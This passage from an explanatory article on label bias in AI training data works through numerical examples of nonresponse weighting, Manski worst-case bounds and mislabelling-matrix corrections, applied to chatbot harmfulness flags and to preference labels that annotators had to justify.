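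Correction is also harder when response rates are very low. Suppose a better button doubles the odds of responding for the users in the running example, who started at 1% and 3%. A's recorded share would rise only from 33.3% to 33.8%, and detecting that difference would take about 180,000 labels from each group. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) nevertheless applied Heckman's correction to a survey of professors that about 1.9% completed without incentives or reminders and 4.5% completed with both. With so few responses, the result depends heavily on the form of the model.

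### What 18 labels establish without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski proposed calculating the range of results consistent with the data when the analyst assumes nothing about the missing people. In the running example, this gives the earlier range for A's share, from 0.6% if all 982 silent users prefer B to 98.8% if they all prefer A.

The distance between these worst-case bounds always equals the share of people who didn't respond, here 98.2%. Collecting 18,000 labels from a million users would leave the bounds just as far apart. To prove without assumptions that most of the 1,000 users prefer A, a developer would need more than 500 of them to choose it.

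Bounds are wide even for surveys with good response rates. For Norwegian employment before the lockdown, they ran from 30% to 83%, and using the random prizes narrowed them only to 34% to 83%. Dutz and colleagues then assumed that people who didn't respond differed from participants in the direction indicated by the prizes. This made the bounds much narrower, but they missed the true value for all six outcomes checked.

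A developer can use the same idea to find out how strong an assumption a conclusion needs. With six labels for A and twelve for B, A is the true favourite only if B's supporters are more than twice as likely to respond as A's. If the developer is confident that B's supporters are between one and five times as likely to respond, A's true share of support lies between 33% and 71%, ignoring chance. Either answer could be the favourite within that range, so an estimate of the response ratio would be worth paying for.

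### Correcting false labels

Weighting can correct for missing labels, but false labels need a different correction. If the developer knows how often each true judgment is recorded as each possible label, they can put these mislabelling rates in a matrix and use it to estimate the true judgments from the recorded ones.

In the earlier example of 1,000 chatbot answers, 200 of them harmful, annotators had to write a reason for each flag. Their matrix was:

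| | Recorded as harmful | Recorded as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 75% | 25% |
| Truly safe | 2% | 98% |

They flagged 16.6% of all answers. The true share follows from subtracting the false alarms and rescaling:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.166 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.25 − 0.02) = 0.20, the correct 20%. The correction becomes unstable as the two error rates grow, because the denominator approaches zero. If they add up to 100%, annotators flag harmful and harmless answers equally often, so the labels contain no information about which answers are harmful.

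The developer can estimate the matrix by having experts check a random subset of the answers, including some that annotators marked as safe. If the subset contains 100 truly harmful answers, the estimated miss rate would typically be off by about four percentage points by chance. An estimated miss rate of 35% instead of 25% would raise the corrected share of harmful answers from 20% to 23%.

Developers can also use the matrix in training. The model predicts the probability that an answer is truly harmful, and the matrix converts this into the probability that an annotator would flag it. Training then compares this second probability with the recorded label. The model can learn that "safe" labels are sometimes false, although the labels alone don't show which ones are.

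For preferences, the reference could be a random subset of pairs that people judge on a quick form with no text box. Suppose 60% of people choose A on that form, but a quarter of those who prefer A switch to B when they have to give a reason. A then gets 45% of the labels, and dividing that share by 0.75 restores the 60%.

One set of rates is unlikely to suit every pair, though. Suppose that nobody switches when A is better on facts, but half of A's supporters switch when A is better in tone. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the average rate is still a quarter. If A's true share is 60% in every pair, its recorded share would be 60% in the factual pairs and 30% in the tone pairs. The correction would raise these to 80% and 40%. Their average is the correct 60%, but the share for each kind of pair is wrong, and B still wins the tone pairs. The developer would need separate rates for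 each kind of comparison, and therefore a larger reference set.

The reference also has to be better than the labels it corrects. Experts can check a tax deadline, but on a question of taste they would replace the annotators' preferences with their own. A quick form spares annotators the pressure to justify a choice, but they may also click more carelessly.

Reweighting cannot repair a judgment that changed because the person had to justify it. If everyone responds, there is no missing group to give more weight, so the 45% does not change. Weighting by age or country would help only if the people who switched were concentrated in groups that supplied too many labels. A mislabelling matrix can recover the average only if the developer collected some judgments without asking for reasons.

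Even using the matrix means assuming that an annotator who gives a false label has a different, true preference. That is true of an annotator who still prefers A but records B because it is easier to defend, but not of the women who analysed their reasons for liking posters, because they seem to have sincerely preferred different posters for a while. A developer with labels like theirs has to decide on non-statistical grounds whether to train on what people prefer before or after they explain themselves.
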